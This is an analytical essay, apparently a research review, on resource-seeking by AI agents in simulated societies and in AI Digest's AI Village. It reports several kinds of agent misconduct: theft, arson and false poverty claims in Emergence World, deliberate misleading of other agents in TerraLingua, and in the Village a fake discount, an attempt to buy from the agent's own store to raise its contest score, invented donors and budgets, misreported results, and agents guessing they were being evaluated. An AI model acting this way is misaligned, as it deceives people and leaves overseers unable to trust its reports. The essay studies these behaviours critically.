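| Claude | 10 | 0 | 0.48 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3 | 0.51 | 3 |
| Grok | 0 | 4.6 | none left to measure | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | none left to measure | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04 to 4.2, by model | 0.59 | 7 |

The Grok agents fought, stole and burned buildings, and all of them were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules and never voted, and they died too. Incompetence explains both outcomes better than greed or restraint does. If every capable model had a strong drive to gather resources, the twenty agents probably would not have let their energy run out after a warning in capital letters.

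Violence was also more common than theft. Of the 237 violations Akkil and colleagues counted in the mixed world, only 24 were thefts. Most of the rest were assaults and arson, which bring in no credits. Two Gemini agents, Flora and the behaviour analyst Mira, committed 216 of the violations. The researchers say that violation rates depend on the model rather than the role, but the third Gemini agent in that world committed only three. Kade, the only Claude agent that stole, did so twice, both times from Flora, apparently in retaliation for Flora burning down Kade's home twice. The totals also don't separate thefts by agents about to die from thefts by agents with comfortable balances, and only the latter would suggest excess.

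The false claims of poverty are the best evidence that agents asked for more than they needed at the time. Agents told their neighbours that they had no credits and would soon shut down, when the ledger showed they had credits to spend. The Claude world, which had no crime, had the most confirmed cases. The 18 cases come from about six episodes at most, because a plea sent to five neighbours counts as five cases. An agent with a few credits might have asked for more because it was saving for its next recharge, but that would not explain why it claimed to have none.

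Mira's behavior in the Grok world is harder to explain as prudence. It held about 15 credits, five times its starting allowance, yet kept announcing that it was dying and needed one more, and it never recharged. This is literally acquisition past the point of use, although Mira more likely failed to connect its credits with its survival than set out to accumulate wealth.

The study can't show how common hoarding was. Akkil and colleagues list it among the forbidden acts, but neither the founding constitution nor the prompt text they reproduce mentions it. They had a language model check all 70,489 actions for violations, in batches of 50, and it found no hoarding in any world. They rightly don't treat that zero as informative, because hoarding shows up in how a balance changes over days. The inequality figures don't show how common it was either. Only three agents survived in the mixed world,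 and the usual Gini formula can't go above 0.67 for three agents. That world's value of 0.59 therefore means one agent held roughly nine-tenths of the credits, which it could have accumulated simply by winning grants.

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same broad outcome each time, but the numbers here come from one representative run per world. They also chose cheaper models, so the results do not rank the companies' best models.

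### TerraLingua: what the dead leave behind

In TerraLingua, a grid world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, every agent dies within 100 steps. Each agent starts with 50 units of energy, loses one per step and eats to get more. It can give energy to a neighbour, take energy from a neighbour, or use energy to produce a child. It can also write short texts, called artifacts, that stay on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy. All the agents ran on one fairly small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

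In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents lose their energy when they die, except for what they have passed on, but the text artifacts they write can last forever, so text accumulates across generations far more easily than energy. In the standard condition, the longest chain of artifacts that built on one another averaged 175 artifacts. Some artifacts were practical, such as maps of food and rules for sharing energy, and others were political. Late in one run, an agent wrote an artifact ordering everyone to report to a command hub, and agents responded with manifestos for freedom.

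The researchers varied the prompt and ran each condition five times. The standard prompt told agents that they had no set goal and listed things they might do, including surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting. A second version gave only the rules of the world. A third told agents that they were driven to create and innovate.

| Prompt | Artifacts per agent | Average life of the population, in steps |
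|---|---|---|
| No set goal, with suggestions | 5.31 | 1,671 |
| Rules only | 2.33 | 1,590 |
| Be creative | 9.62 | 108 |

Agents with the creative prompt wrote nearly twice as much as usual, did little foraging and had almost no children. Their populations lasted only slightly longer than one lifetime. Without eating, they would have used up their 50 units by step 50, so some of them must have eaten, and the main cause of the collapse was probably the lack of children. A single paragraph of instructions diverted them from the resources that would have kept their society going, as one would expect if the gathering depended on context.

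The version with only the rules is the baseline that Emergence World lacks. Populations in that version lasted almost as long as the standard ones, so the agents didn't need a suggestion to survive in order to look for food, though they still knew they would die without food.

Hostile acts were rare overall, but among groups of agents, aggression and displays of dominance were most common where food was plentiful. One agent there took 20 units from another and announced that it was "continuing to assert dominance in the area". Agents in that condition also remembered 20 steps, compared with one in the standard world, so food may not explain the whole difference between the two. A condition with the same long memory but scarce food is a better comparison, and it had less aggression than the one with plentiful food. This aggression amid plentiful food is the nearest thing in these worlds to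 taking without need. However, some agents had a high personality score for dominance, which the prompt could turn into an instruction to be controlling. Counting how much energy agents had left when they died of old age would directly check whether they took more than they could use.

Scarcity also led to some acquisitive behaviour. One agent left an artifact warning that the south had little food, and its reasoning shows it meant to mislead others so that it would have "a clear path".

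In another condition, agents could write artifacts but never see any. They still wrote an average of 3.29 each, much as the AI Village's agents would later keep records that nobody read. Writing used no energy, and agents that remembered only one step were unlikely to notice that nobody responded. These agents also took energy from one another far more often than in other conditions. *TerraLingua* attributes this to the loss of shared records that had helped agents cooperate. A simpler explanation may be that the agents had fewer other things to do without artifacts to pick up or edit.

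### AIvilization v0: who gets rich

*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform, launched in August 2025, where people create agents and give them instructions. Tens of thousands of agents eat, sleep, study, work, make goods and trade. The researchers measure an agent's net worth as its coins plus the market value of its goods.

Agents trade with an automated pool for each good, not directly with one another. The number of items in a pool times the number of coins in it stays constant. If a pool holds 100 fish and 1,000 coins, a fish costs about 10 coins. An agent that buys 10 fish leaves 90, so the pool must now hold 1,111 coins, and the agent has paid 111. At the new price of 12.35 coins, the agent's 10 fish are worth 123, although selling them back would bring only 111. Stockpiling therefore makes an agent slightly richer on paper. Selling to a pool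 also creates new money, so one agent can grow rich without taking coins from another, and the platform's actions don't include theft.

Agents with more education and better jobs are wealthier. Among 11,856 employed agents, the median cleaner had 26,000 coins and the median chief executive had 7.97 million, about 300 times as much. Fan and colleagues say they designed this gradient. The rules make better jobs pay more and require more education and better housing, but the agents sorted themselves into the jobs.

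The fortunes are not evidence of a drive to accumulate, because an agent's long-term goal may come from the platform, its own reflection or its human owner, and an owner who wants a rich character can ask for one. Net worth in this world also has no natural ceiling, unlike energy in TerraLingua, so no particular balance is clearly too much.

Fan and colleagues also ran controlled experiments with 80 agents for each version of the scaffold. When they told agents to accumulate wealth and education, average net worth ranged from about 164,000 to 260,000 coins, depending on how the scaffold divided up the planning. Since these agents all had the same goal, the scaffold accounted for a large part of their apparent drive to make money. In another task, the researchers told agents to try as many different actions as they could, without mentioning wealth. The results for that task give the number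 of actions but not the agents' bank balances, which would have been a useful baseline.

### Are the models playing a part?

Language models learn from many novels, films and game guides, and these prompts read like the opening of a survival story. A model may attack its neighbour because characters in such stories do. The dialogue can sound scripted, as when an agent in the Sugarscape-style world announced before an attack, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

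The added "game" sentence is the most direct test of this objection. GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six to one in six, and Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the original attacks reflected a real survival instinct. The result counts against one version of the objection, because if GPT-4o had attacked because it treated the scenario as a game, telling it so should not have made it peaceful. But the model may have been following a grim survival story at first and switched to a friendlier one when the prompt included the word "game". The samples are also small. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked just as often with the sentence as without it.

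The other designs help a little. TerraLingua has versions without suggested goals and without personalities, though its prompt still describes each agent as a "living being". In Emergence World, different models given the same script produced very different societies, so the script can't be the only cause. But Grok and Claude may have learned to play the same part differently. Emergence World's real weather and news make it less like a closed game, but its agents are still told that the world has "many secrets to uncover".

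None of these studies changed the story while keeping the same numerical rules. Energy could be described as a storage quota, for example, and death as the end of a batch job. If agents still took from their neighbours at the same rate, the survival story could not be the reason. The office tasks used by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have less of a survival story, but they differ too much from these worlds to compare rates.

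The objection is stronger against claims about motive than against claims about behaviour. An agent that steals credits while playing a role has still taken them, and a company that gives an agent the title of resource strategist has also assigned it a role. It is unclear whether an agent that kills for food in a grid world would do anything comparable when its prompt mentions neither hunger nor enemies.

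## How the AI Village runs and what its agents are given

The agents in the AI Village have no energy meter and cannot starve, so a survival story in the prompt can't explain any gathering beyond what they need. But strangers send emails, viewers make donations and staff change the software, so to judge what an agent gathered, we need to know what it had at the start and who else was involved.

### From four agents to 27

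Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming the whole thing. *Season recap of the village* describes how AI Digest, which builds demonstrations to help people understand what AI can do, tried the idea with four agents and one shared goal. Willison says the organisation behind the project is Sage, a non-profit loosely affiliated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

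The Village opened at the start of April 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. By the 23rd day, staff had replaced all but Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Village has since grown in both agents and hours. The table takes its 2025 figures from *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a review by Tekofsky, a member of staff; its June 2026 figures from *How the AI Village works*, by Binksmith, AI Digest's founder; and its August 2026 figures from *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer.

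| Period | Agents running at once | Hours each weekday |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 |

Four agents running for two hours each weekday work 40 agent-hours a week, while 27 agents running for eight hours work 1,080. The agents of August 2026 could therefore open ten times as many accounts per week as the first four did and still open fewer per agent-hour. Running costs have grown more slowly than the hours, from about $3,700 a month in the first season to about $10,000 in June 2026, when the agents ran for a combined total of at least 300 hours a week. Kokotajlo donated $100,000 towards the expansion, according to *The AI Village*, a mid-2025 interview with Binksmith on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

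Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* compares the Village's 435 days with 48 hours for Smallville and two weeks for Emergence World. The Village's count includes weekends, and its agents run for only part of each weekday. On the published schedule, 435 days comes to about 1,000 hours of activity, or six weeks round the clock. On that schedule, the Village has also stopped and resumed about 300 times, and each time the agents have had to rely on their notes.

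### One turn through the loop

Each prompt begins with text from the staff describing the agent's situation, its tools and the current goal, followed by the agent's memory file. The prompt ends with recent events, including group chat messages, the agent's own latest actions and the thoughts it wrote as it took them. The model replies with one action, such as a click at set coordinates, some typing or a chat message, and the next prompt includes a screenshot of the result.

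Suppose an agent has written a blog post and clicks "Publish". If the click lands, the next screenshot might show an option to email subscribers, which takes another turn to handle. If the click misses by a few pixels, the screen doesn't change, and the model has to work out whether it missed or the site is broken. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to attribute failed clicks to the site. Tekofsky reports that it couldn't list a product for sale for most of two weeks because it kept misclicking. So an agent with few accounts may have tried to open more and failed.

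The agents don't all have the same tools. Models other than Claude were poor at judging where to click, so the staff gave them a function that returns the coordinates of a button. Gemini agents also get a written reminder to use it. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so it works through typed commands, with a script for Gmail, and sometimes asks other agents to do tasks that need a mouse. If DeepSeek opened fewer web accounts than Claude, these limits alone might explain why.

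In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Binksmith said the key principle was not to get in the way of the models' capabilities. But even a light scaffold can steer them. The early agents wrote a huge number of Google Docs and tried to share them with one another, although they could have pasted the text into the chat. Binksmith thinks they did so because the prompt mentioned their Google accounts, which is probably a better explanation than a liking for hoarding documents. When he pointed out how inefficient this was, the agents banned Google Docs and started writing LibreOffice documents, which they couldn't share at all.

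### Memory that outlasts the goal

In the first months, an agent could add a line to its memory after each chat message or computer session. The current scaffold encourages it to consolidate its memory every 40 actions. The software adds the agent's note to the end of the memory file, and the agent begins a new session with the updated file and little else.

The file would eventually fill the context window, so when it passes a certain length the agent has to rewrite it to be shorter. The staff encourage agents to keep as much information as they can and want to, and don't allow extremely short rewrites, which could erase most of an agent's memory. A long memory file is therefore partly a result of the staff's rules. We can learn more about an agent from what it chooses to keep, because nobody tells it whether to keep a donor's address or replace it with a list of bugs.

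An agent can search the Village's history for something it has forgotten, but only if it realises that something is missing. It asks a question about a range of dates, and another AI reads the chat transcript for that period and writes an answer. The search covers the chat but not the computer sessions, so it would presumably miss an account that the agent opened without mentioning it in the chat.

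When the staff set a new goal, they replace the reminder in the prompt but leave the memory file unchanged. Retired agents can also return with their memories intact. If an agent keeps pursuing last month's goal, the most likely cause is its own notes, followed by unfinished projects, messages from other agents and late replies in its inbox. The staff's current instructions are unlikely to be the cause.

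An agent can also forget about access it still has. Binksmith says an agent sometimes forgets that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

### What every agent starts with

Only what an agent obtains beyond what it was given at the start counts as gathered. The right-hand column gives examples of what would count for each item.

| What the staff provide | What an agent can do with it | What would count as gathered |
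|---|---|---|
| Linux computer | Install any program, store files, browse the web | Computing power from somewhere else |
| Google Workspace account | Send email, write documents, sign in to other sites | Accounts on other sites, contacts |
| GitHub account and membership of the Village's organisation | Store and publish code | Access to other people's projects, followers |
| Shared Cloudflare token | Put websites with databases online | A hosting account of its own |
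| Group chat | Talk to other agents and read their messages | Authority over other agents |

The computers are virtual machines rented from a cloud provider. The Cloudflare token, a credential for a web-hosting service, belongs to the GitHub organisation, so an agent that joins the Village can publish websites without signing up for anything. The agents do not seem to have been given money at first, since Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* listed access to money among the things to try later.

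The Google account matters most for this question because many websites let people sign in with Google. Some agents have used it to join Substack, Twitter and Printful, a company that prints and ships merchandise to order. On sites that accept this login, opening an account may take only a few clicks, so having one is weak evidence of how much an agent wanted it. Using an account to reach people is harder, since agents now need staff approval before they contact strangers.

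The agents have standing access to several of these items, which they did nothing to obtain and need do nothing to keep. An agent can still have its email address and the hosting token six months after a fundraiser without having tried to keep them. Copying the token somewhere private in case the staff revoked it would be an attempt to keep it.

### Who else has a hand in it

Staff usually announce a new goal in the chat on Monday. Early goals often ran longer than a week, and the first fundraiser lasted 38 days, according to AI Digest's timeline. The agents work together on some goals, such as organising an event, and compete on others, such as making the most profit from a merchandise store. Staff occasionally let the agents pick their own goals.

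The goal therefore matters when interpreting what an agent gathers. An agent that raises money for a fundraiser, or gains subscribers when given a Substack goal, is doing what it was told. The weeks when agents choose their own goals give better evidence of whether they seek resources without being told to, although even then they have months of notes about earlier fundraisers and shops.

In June 2026, when the agents ran for 20 hours a week, the staff typically sent one message to start the goal and one to four more during the week. They step in to fix technical faults or explain something they forgot to put in the prompt. If the agents drift far from the goal, the staff sometimes correct them and sometimes wait to see what happens. These messages are visible in the chat. Kozobarich says the Village also added an automatic nudge to remind agents when they were idling. An agent that keeps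 busy after finishing its work may be responding to a nudge, so it helps to check the logs for one before interpreting the agent's persistence.

Viewers had far more influence in the early months, when anyone could write in the group chat. They helped agents that were stuck, gave them tasks and sometimes trolled them. According to *Season recap of the village*, visitors got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make arcade games and Gemini 2.5 Pro to tutor mathematics in Spanish, and inspired an attempt to set up an OnlyFans page. In a list of accounts without this context, the page would look like an agent's own idea for earning money.

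The operators' accounts differ on when viewers stopped being able to write in the chat. Binksmith says they could do so from April to August 2025, while Tekofsky says the staff closed the chat midway through the merchandise competition, which ended in July. For anything that happened that summer, checking the log for human messages is safer than relying on either date. The agents could still pick up suggestions after the chat closed, because they browse the web and receive emails. Binksmith says only that their strategies since then are "probably" their own invention.

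The staff also usually split the chat into two rooms. #best holds the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model, and #rest holds the other agents. The split lets the staff watch the newest models without interruptions from weaker ones and compare the two groups. Because the staff choose each agent's room, an agent may dominate #rest partly because they have put its strongest rivals in #best.

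### A public record with gaps

Researchers can now check much of this in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which contains about 1.14 million turns of computer use, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memories, along with screenshots and the sequence of goals. People have to apply for access and promise not to train AI systems on the data without permission. AI Digest also offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing the dataset.

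The documentation warns that agents misreport what they did and advises checking their accounts against the screenshots. If an agent writes "I now have 500 contacts", the dataset contains good evidence that it wrote the sentence but may contain no evidence that the contacts exist. The daily summaries need similar care because a language model wrote them without seeing what happened in the computer sessions.

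Changes to the scaffold can look like changes in the agents. At one consolidation per 40 actions, the turns and chat messages in the dataset would produce only about 32,000 memories, a fifth of the actual number. Much of the difference probably comes from the older system, which let agents save a line after every message. A graph of memories per agent might therefore fall steeply when the system changed, even if no agent had become less inclined to keep things. To help readers distinguish the two kinds of change, AI Digest publishes a dated list of changes to prompts, tools and memory.

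The public files leave out the exact prompts, though vetted researchers may be able to get them separately, and the Village's code isn't open source. This makes it harder to work out agents' motives, since a single line in a prompt can explain a habit. The files also replace passwords and access tokens with a placeholder, which is necessary but makes it harder to tell whether an agent kept one credential for months or obtained several.

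### How much one village can show

Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs", meaning concrete examples of what agents can do with a lot of autonomy. Another run might turn out completely differently. This is the right way to read them, because one well-documented case of an agent hoarding money would show that such agents can do it, but not how often to expect it.

Finding no cases would also prove little. If one agent in ten would take a resource it didn't need, there would still be a 6% chance that none of 27 independent agents took it (0.9 to the power of 27). Village agents read the same chat and pick up one another's beliefs, so 27 of them provide less evidence than 27 independent agents would.

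The Village has generally run one instance of each model, with one memory that continues from month to month. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, used its memory to record repeated faults and came to expect more of them. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same habit, which can't be determined from the Village alone. Likewise, if one Claude agent collects contacts, the habit might come from the model or from something the agent wrote in its notes earlier.

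AI Digest runs a single "canonical" village instead of many short ones. In a comment under *Season recap of the village*, the operators explain that they wanted the public to be able to follow it. They have also run a few comparisons on the side. When they repeated a gaming competition without letting the agents share information, the agents stuck with whichever game they had found first, whereas in the Village they had copied one another's choices. Such comparisons would also work for resources. For example, several fresh copies of one model could be given the same fundraiser and then the same unrelated goal.

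Removing agents also skews the record. The staff retired Grok 4 because it couldn't use the tools, and o3 after it had spent months spreading false information. Both decisions were sensible for keeping the village running, but an agent that misleads the others is especially relevant to a study of influence, and removing it leaves a better-behaved group. Binksmith says removals for disruption are rare and that none had been necessary for many months by June 2026, so this matters more for the early record.

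The agents' audience and customers were also unusual, because they were often Village viewers. A sale to a fan of the project is little evidence of how the agents would do with people who had never heard of it. A reader asked how many donors gave because they found the bots funny, and the operators replied that they hadn't asked the donors.

By late 2025, the agents more often assumed that they were in training or an evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that it was December 31st "in this simulation". Such beliefs could distort the evidence in either direction. An agent that thinks someone is grading it may not take money that it otherwise would, while one that thinks the real people it emails are fictional may be more careless with them. The effect could be large, since a single sentence about a game seemed to change GPT-4o's behaviour in Masumori and Ikegami's world.

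A weak scaffold might also hold the agents back, making them look less acquisitive than they are. To check this, the staff added a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Over four months, they noticed no major difference in competence between the two agents. Binksmith concludes that the Village scaffold probably doesn't hold the models back much, at least compared with the best general-purpose alternatives.

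I accept that conclusion about competence with some caution, since it rests on the staff's impressions of two agents. It doesn't cover whether the two gathered different things, but the dataset includes the second agent's sessions, so someone could count what each gathered. Binksmith also grants that specialised scaffolds would do better in particular areas, as they have in Pokémon, where developers built tools to help models read the game. If a Village agent fails to build a following, the same model might still succeed with software made for that task.

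## Money the Village agents raised, earned and imagined

The agents' first goal in the Village was to choose a charity together and raise as much money as they could for it. The goal had no upper limit, so the sum they raised isn't evidence that they gathered more than they should have. It matters more where the money went and whether any agent tried to keep some of it.

### Two donation pages

The agents began by searching the web and writing documents. o1 built a spreadsheet to compare charities, and GPT-4o leaned towards the World Wildlife Fund. After what Binksmith called "much deliberation", they chose Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to young children. They had been reading GiveWell, which assesses how much good charities do per dollar. They set a target of $3,500, their estimate of what it costs the charity to save one life.

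Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened a donation page on the fundraising site JustGiving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to do the same but got stuck at a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". Viewers urged it to click, but according to AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a profile written by a language model, it kept concluding that it couldn't complete the check. Some supporters in the EU couldn't give to the first page because of a payment problem, so the agents opened another for a second charity, the Malaria Consortium, as they explained on JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*. That page had its own target of $3,500.

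Published figures for the campaign differ slightly. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* shows $1,481.00, and the Malaria Consortium page shows $502.26, which the operators give as $503. Using the operators' figure, the total is $1,984, or 28% of the combined target, which AI Digest often rounds to $2,000. The campaign lasted 38 days according to AI Digest's timeline, and 30 days at about two hours a day according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. The 38 calendar days included 28 weekdays, so both figures probably describe the same roughly 60 hours of running time.

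### What brought the donations in

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the promotion. It ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public, sent a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. AI Digest's *o1* describes o1, another of the agents, spending six days trying to email one press release with an attachment.

Nobody has published a breakdown linking donations to particular posts, but notes from two retired agents roughly show when the money arrived. o1's memory, saved when it left in mid-April, records a total of $400. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory from 23 April lists $1,451 for Helen Keller International and $253 for the Malaria Consortium. If both notes were up to date, about $1,300 arrived in roughly a week, which is two-thirds of the final total. The Helen Keller page gained only $30 in the remaining 16 days. A few large donations could explain this pattern even if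 the promotion had little effect on anyone else.

On the last day, the agents' appeal *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* listed 17 supporters on one page and nine on the other, an average of about $76 per supporter. Many of them were probably watching the Village, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list of donors includes "ImaginativeLocust" and "HorribleSwan", which follow the same pattern as viewers' names in the chat.

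The agents spent much of their time on tasks that didn't bring in money. Tekofsky says they wrote so many Google Docs, progress trackers and reports that the staff had to urge them to do something else. There is no published count of the hours, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profile gives some idea of how they were spent. It lists about 73 Google Docs, and the agent's last four computer sessions, all within 15 minutes, were for verifying donations or donation links.

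Checking a total is weak evidence against a strong drive to acquire money. It doesn't increase the total, but these agents were bad at choosing what to do next whatever the goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sensibly planned to thank donors by email, which can lead to further gifts, but it wrote the whole message and then made up an address to send it to.

The agents also had no bills to pay, because AI Digest covered the cost of running the Village, so an agent that held back some of the donations would have had no expenses to spend them on. Going by the rough monthly cost that Binksmith gave The Cognitive Revolution, running the Village for those 38 days cost about twice what the agents raised.

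### More capable agents raised $510

In April 2026, the agents marked the Village's first anniversary by raising money for Doctors Without Borders. Tekofsky (2026) explains in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the staff wanted to run the latest models for a similar number of hours and see how they did with full autonomy. Claude Opus 4.6's donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), shows $505 of a $5,000 goal. The operators' total is $510, and the other $5 may have come through the charity's own donation site, which the agents also advertised.

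| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26, if nobody gave to both charities | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |
| Viewers could write in the agents' chat | Yes | No |
| Agents needed approval to contact strangers | No | Yes |

The later agents produced far more. AI Digest's summary of the campaign lists 29 web pages, two YouTube videos, a trivia game, a game about medical supplies and a poem set to unlock at $500. Tekofsky attributes the lower total mainly to fewer people being excited to follow along, since viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. Viewers could also no longer join the chat to prod and help the agents. By 2026, many people were using agents at work, so a fundraiser run by AI was less novel.

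The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. They had just spent a week interacting with agents outside the Village, and they kept doing so. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Promotion to AIs could still raise money, because some AIs work for people who can donate. One donation came jointly from another Claude Opus 4.6 and the person it works for, who had met the Village agents during an earlier goal.

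The approval rule deserves more weight than Tekofsky's article gives it. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could send a press release to anyone. But Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that the agents had submitted several outreach plans and were waiting for the staff to review them. A technical fault then lost a whole day's requests. Binksmith says that agents don't need approval to contact AIs outside the Village, so the rule may partly explain why they spent so much time on ClawPrint.

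For a while, the agents also thought they had already beaten the previous year's total, which they believed was $232. They were celebrating when Binksmith told them the true figure. They had raised $300 by then and raised another $210 by the end. But the next day the staff also fixed the approval tool and urged the agents to be more creative, so the later donations can't all be attributed to the correction.

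The two runs can't show which change mattered most, because the models, audience, charity, donation site and rules for contacting people all differed, and each set of conditions ran only once. A smaller audience would explain why there were about a third fewer donors, but the average gift also fell by more than half. Two or three large gifts in 2025 could account for much of that fall. Tekofsky calls the Village a field experiment, compares it to anthropology, and points out that the first AI-run fundraiser can't be repeated. A better comparison would run an old model and a new one side by side under the same rules, with the audience split between them at random.

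### The merchandise contest

On 26 June 2025, the staff told four agents to each create a merchandise store and compete to make the most profit. The agents mostly used Printful, which makes each item after a customer orders it, so they could open a store without capital or stock.

Binksmith checked the Printful accounts when the contest ended and announced the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025).

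| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

Revenue adds up to $979 and profit to $255. In the review of 2025, Tekofsky instead says the agents made $200 in sales and Claude Opus 4's competitors made about $40 in profit. The $40 is close to the three competitors' average profit of $43, but the $200 matches neither total. Binksmith's figures are more reliable because they come straight from the accounts.

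The agents got money more slowly by selling than by asking for donations. The contest brought in about $2 of profit per agent-hour, compared with about $8 of donations per agent-hour in the first fundraiser, counting four agents for each hour the Village ran.

The agents had little idea how much they were making. Claude Opus 4 thought it had 40 orders, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro thought they had none. At least three of the four agents gave wrong figures in their chat messages, which makes those messages an unreliable guide to how much the agents wanted money.

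AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, another summary written by a language model, also describes the agents sharing technical fixes, troubleshooting guides and folders with their rivals. This doesn't look like putting profit first, because every fix made a rival more likely to win. But each agent was often stuck and could expect help in return. Their earlier goals had all been collaborative too, and they still had their memory files from those goals.

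During the contest, Claude Opus 4 published more than 25 articles promoting its store, some of them advertising a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. o3 tried the checkout and published an article saying the discount didn't exist, which Claude Opus 4 then used as more publicity. Some of the hype may have been an honest mistake, since Claude Opus 4 had misread its order page. Still, it was trying to get money from customers with a false claim. The staff had told it to make a profit, but they hadn't told it to mislead anyone.

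On the final day, according to the same summary, o3 tried to order from its own store but couldn't load the payment details in time. It is unclear from the summary whose details they were. Buying your own T-shirt at full price loses money because you get back only the profit, so it makes sense only if you want to raise a contest score or somebody else is paying. If o3 was trying to win that way, it was putting the score ahead of money, which fits context-bound behaviour better than a general wish to be rich.

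### The credit card that didn't exist

Some of the largest sums in the agents' plans were imaginary. During the first fundraiser, when Binksmith asked about "major donors", o1 invented three philanthropists and a family foundation. When people doubted its account, it replied that it couldn't confirm or deny any identities.

In May 2025, the agents were planning an event for 100 people, and o3 found venues in the San Francisco area that cost between $460 and $920. When asked how they would pay, o3 mentioned "the shared Agent Village credit card". AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that Binksmith told them there was no such card, and the agents planned to use crowdfunding and ticket sales instead.

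The agents kept approaching expensive venues anyway. In the *Cognitive Revolution* interview, Binksmith recalled that they believed they had a budget of about $2,000 and ranked venues in spreadsheets by features such as wheelchair access. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* says that o3 invented the budget and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with a venue before learning that it cost $7,500. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) gives the full quote as $7,500 to $15,500. Eventually the staff told the agents to pick a park. On the day of the event, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the available funds and found that there were none.

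A likely cause of these inventions is that event organisers in the models' training data usually have a budget and a company card, so a plausible plan includes them. A wish for money is a less likely cause, because an agent that thinks it already has a budget has less reason to look for one, and the agents began planning to raise funds only after they learned that the card didn't exist. o3 also invented a phone and a contact list of 93 people for the same event. Other agents tended to accept such claims and write them into their memories, where they looked the same as facts.

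The false beliefs could still do harm. A venue that spends an afternoon preparing a quote loses that time whether the agent is lying or confused, and if the agents had been able to sign a contract, somebody would have owed the money.

GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake in 2026, when it assumed that it couldn't have a YouTube channel, until a viewer corrected it. What an agent tries to obtain therefore depends partly on whether it knows what it has. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, a later model than o3, had not invented resources as o3 had.

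### Who could spend the money

The donations never passed through an account the agents controlled. JustGiving and Every.org (which the agents used in 2026) collect money for the charity named on a page. The agent that creates the page chooses the charity and writes the appeal, but it can't withdraw anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro said, "We agents never touch the money". In mid-2025, Binksmith said the staff hadn't given the agents bank accounts or "money of any kind".

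It is less clear where the merchandise profits went. Payment services require a verified person behind a store, so the staff gave the agents Binksmith's details, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. The profits presumably went to an account in his name or the organisation's. Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent two weeks blaming its browser for its own misclicks, and it wrote that it might give its $22 to a project that makes browsers more stable. There is no sign that it donated the money or was able to.

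AI Digest's accounts of these goals describe no agent keeping, diverting or reinvesting donations. For the charity money, this is almost no evidence of restraint, because the agents had no way to take the money. The published totals wouldn't reveal a diversion either, because they come from the donation pages and would not include a payment sent anywhere else.

The closest any agent came to holding money was setting up a cryptocurrency wallet. AI Digest's *GPT-4o* says that GPT-4o spent days in April 2025 trying to set up a Phantom wallet for donations. It kept getting stuck on the screen for creating a PIN, so it installed another wallet, MetaMask. Such wallets require no bank or identity check, and whoever has the keys can spend the money, so an agent would have controlled the donations, unlike those made through the JustGiving page.

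The goal didn't require a cryptocurrency wallet, and the campaign already had a way to take donations. But some people prefer to give in cryptocurrency, so a wallet was a reasonable, though careless, way to reach more donors. It's unclear from the summary whether a viewer suggested it, but viewers were making all kinds of suggestions that month. The summary also has no mention of money arriving. GPT-4o left the Village after 12 days of activity, so nobody could see whether it would have passed donations on or returned to the wallet after the fundraiser. In this case, an agent tried to acquire the means to hold money for a purpose that fit its goal.

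To judge whether the agents wanted money for themselves, it is better to look at whether they asked for it than whether they took it, because an agent can ask without a bank account. Any of them could have told donors that it needed funds for its own running costs, or asked Binksmith for a share of the store profits. The published accounts mention no such request. The agents did plan to raise money for a venue, but only when they thought the event needed one. This is modest evidence that they sought money for the task at hand rather than for themselves, and searching the full chat logs for such requests could strengthen or overturn it.

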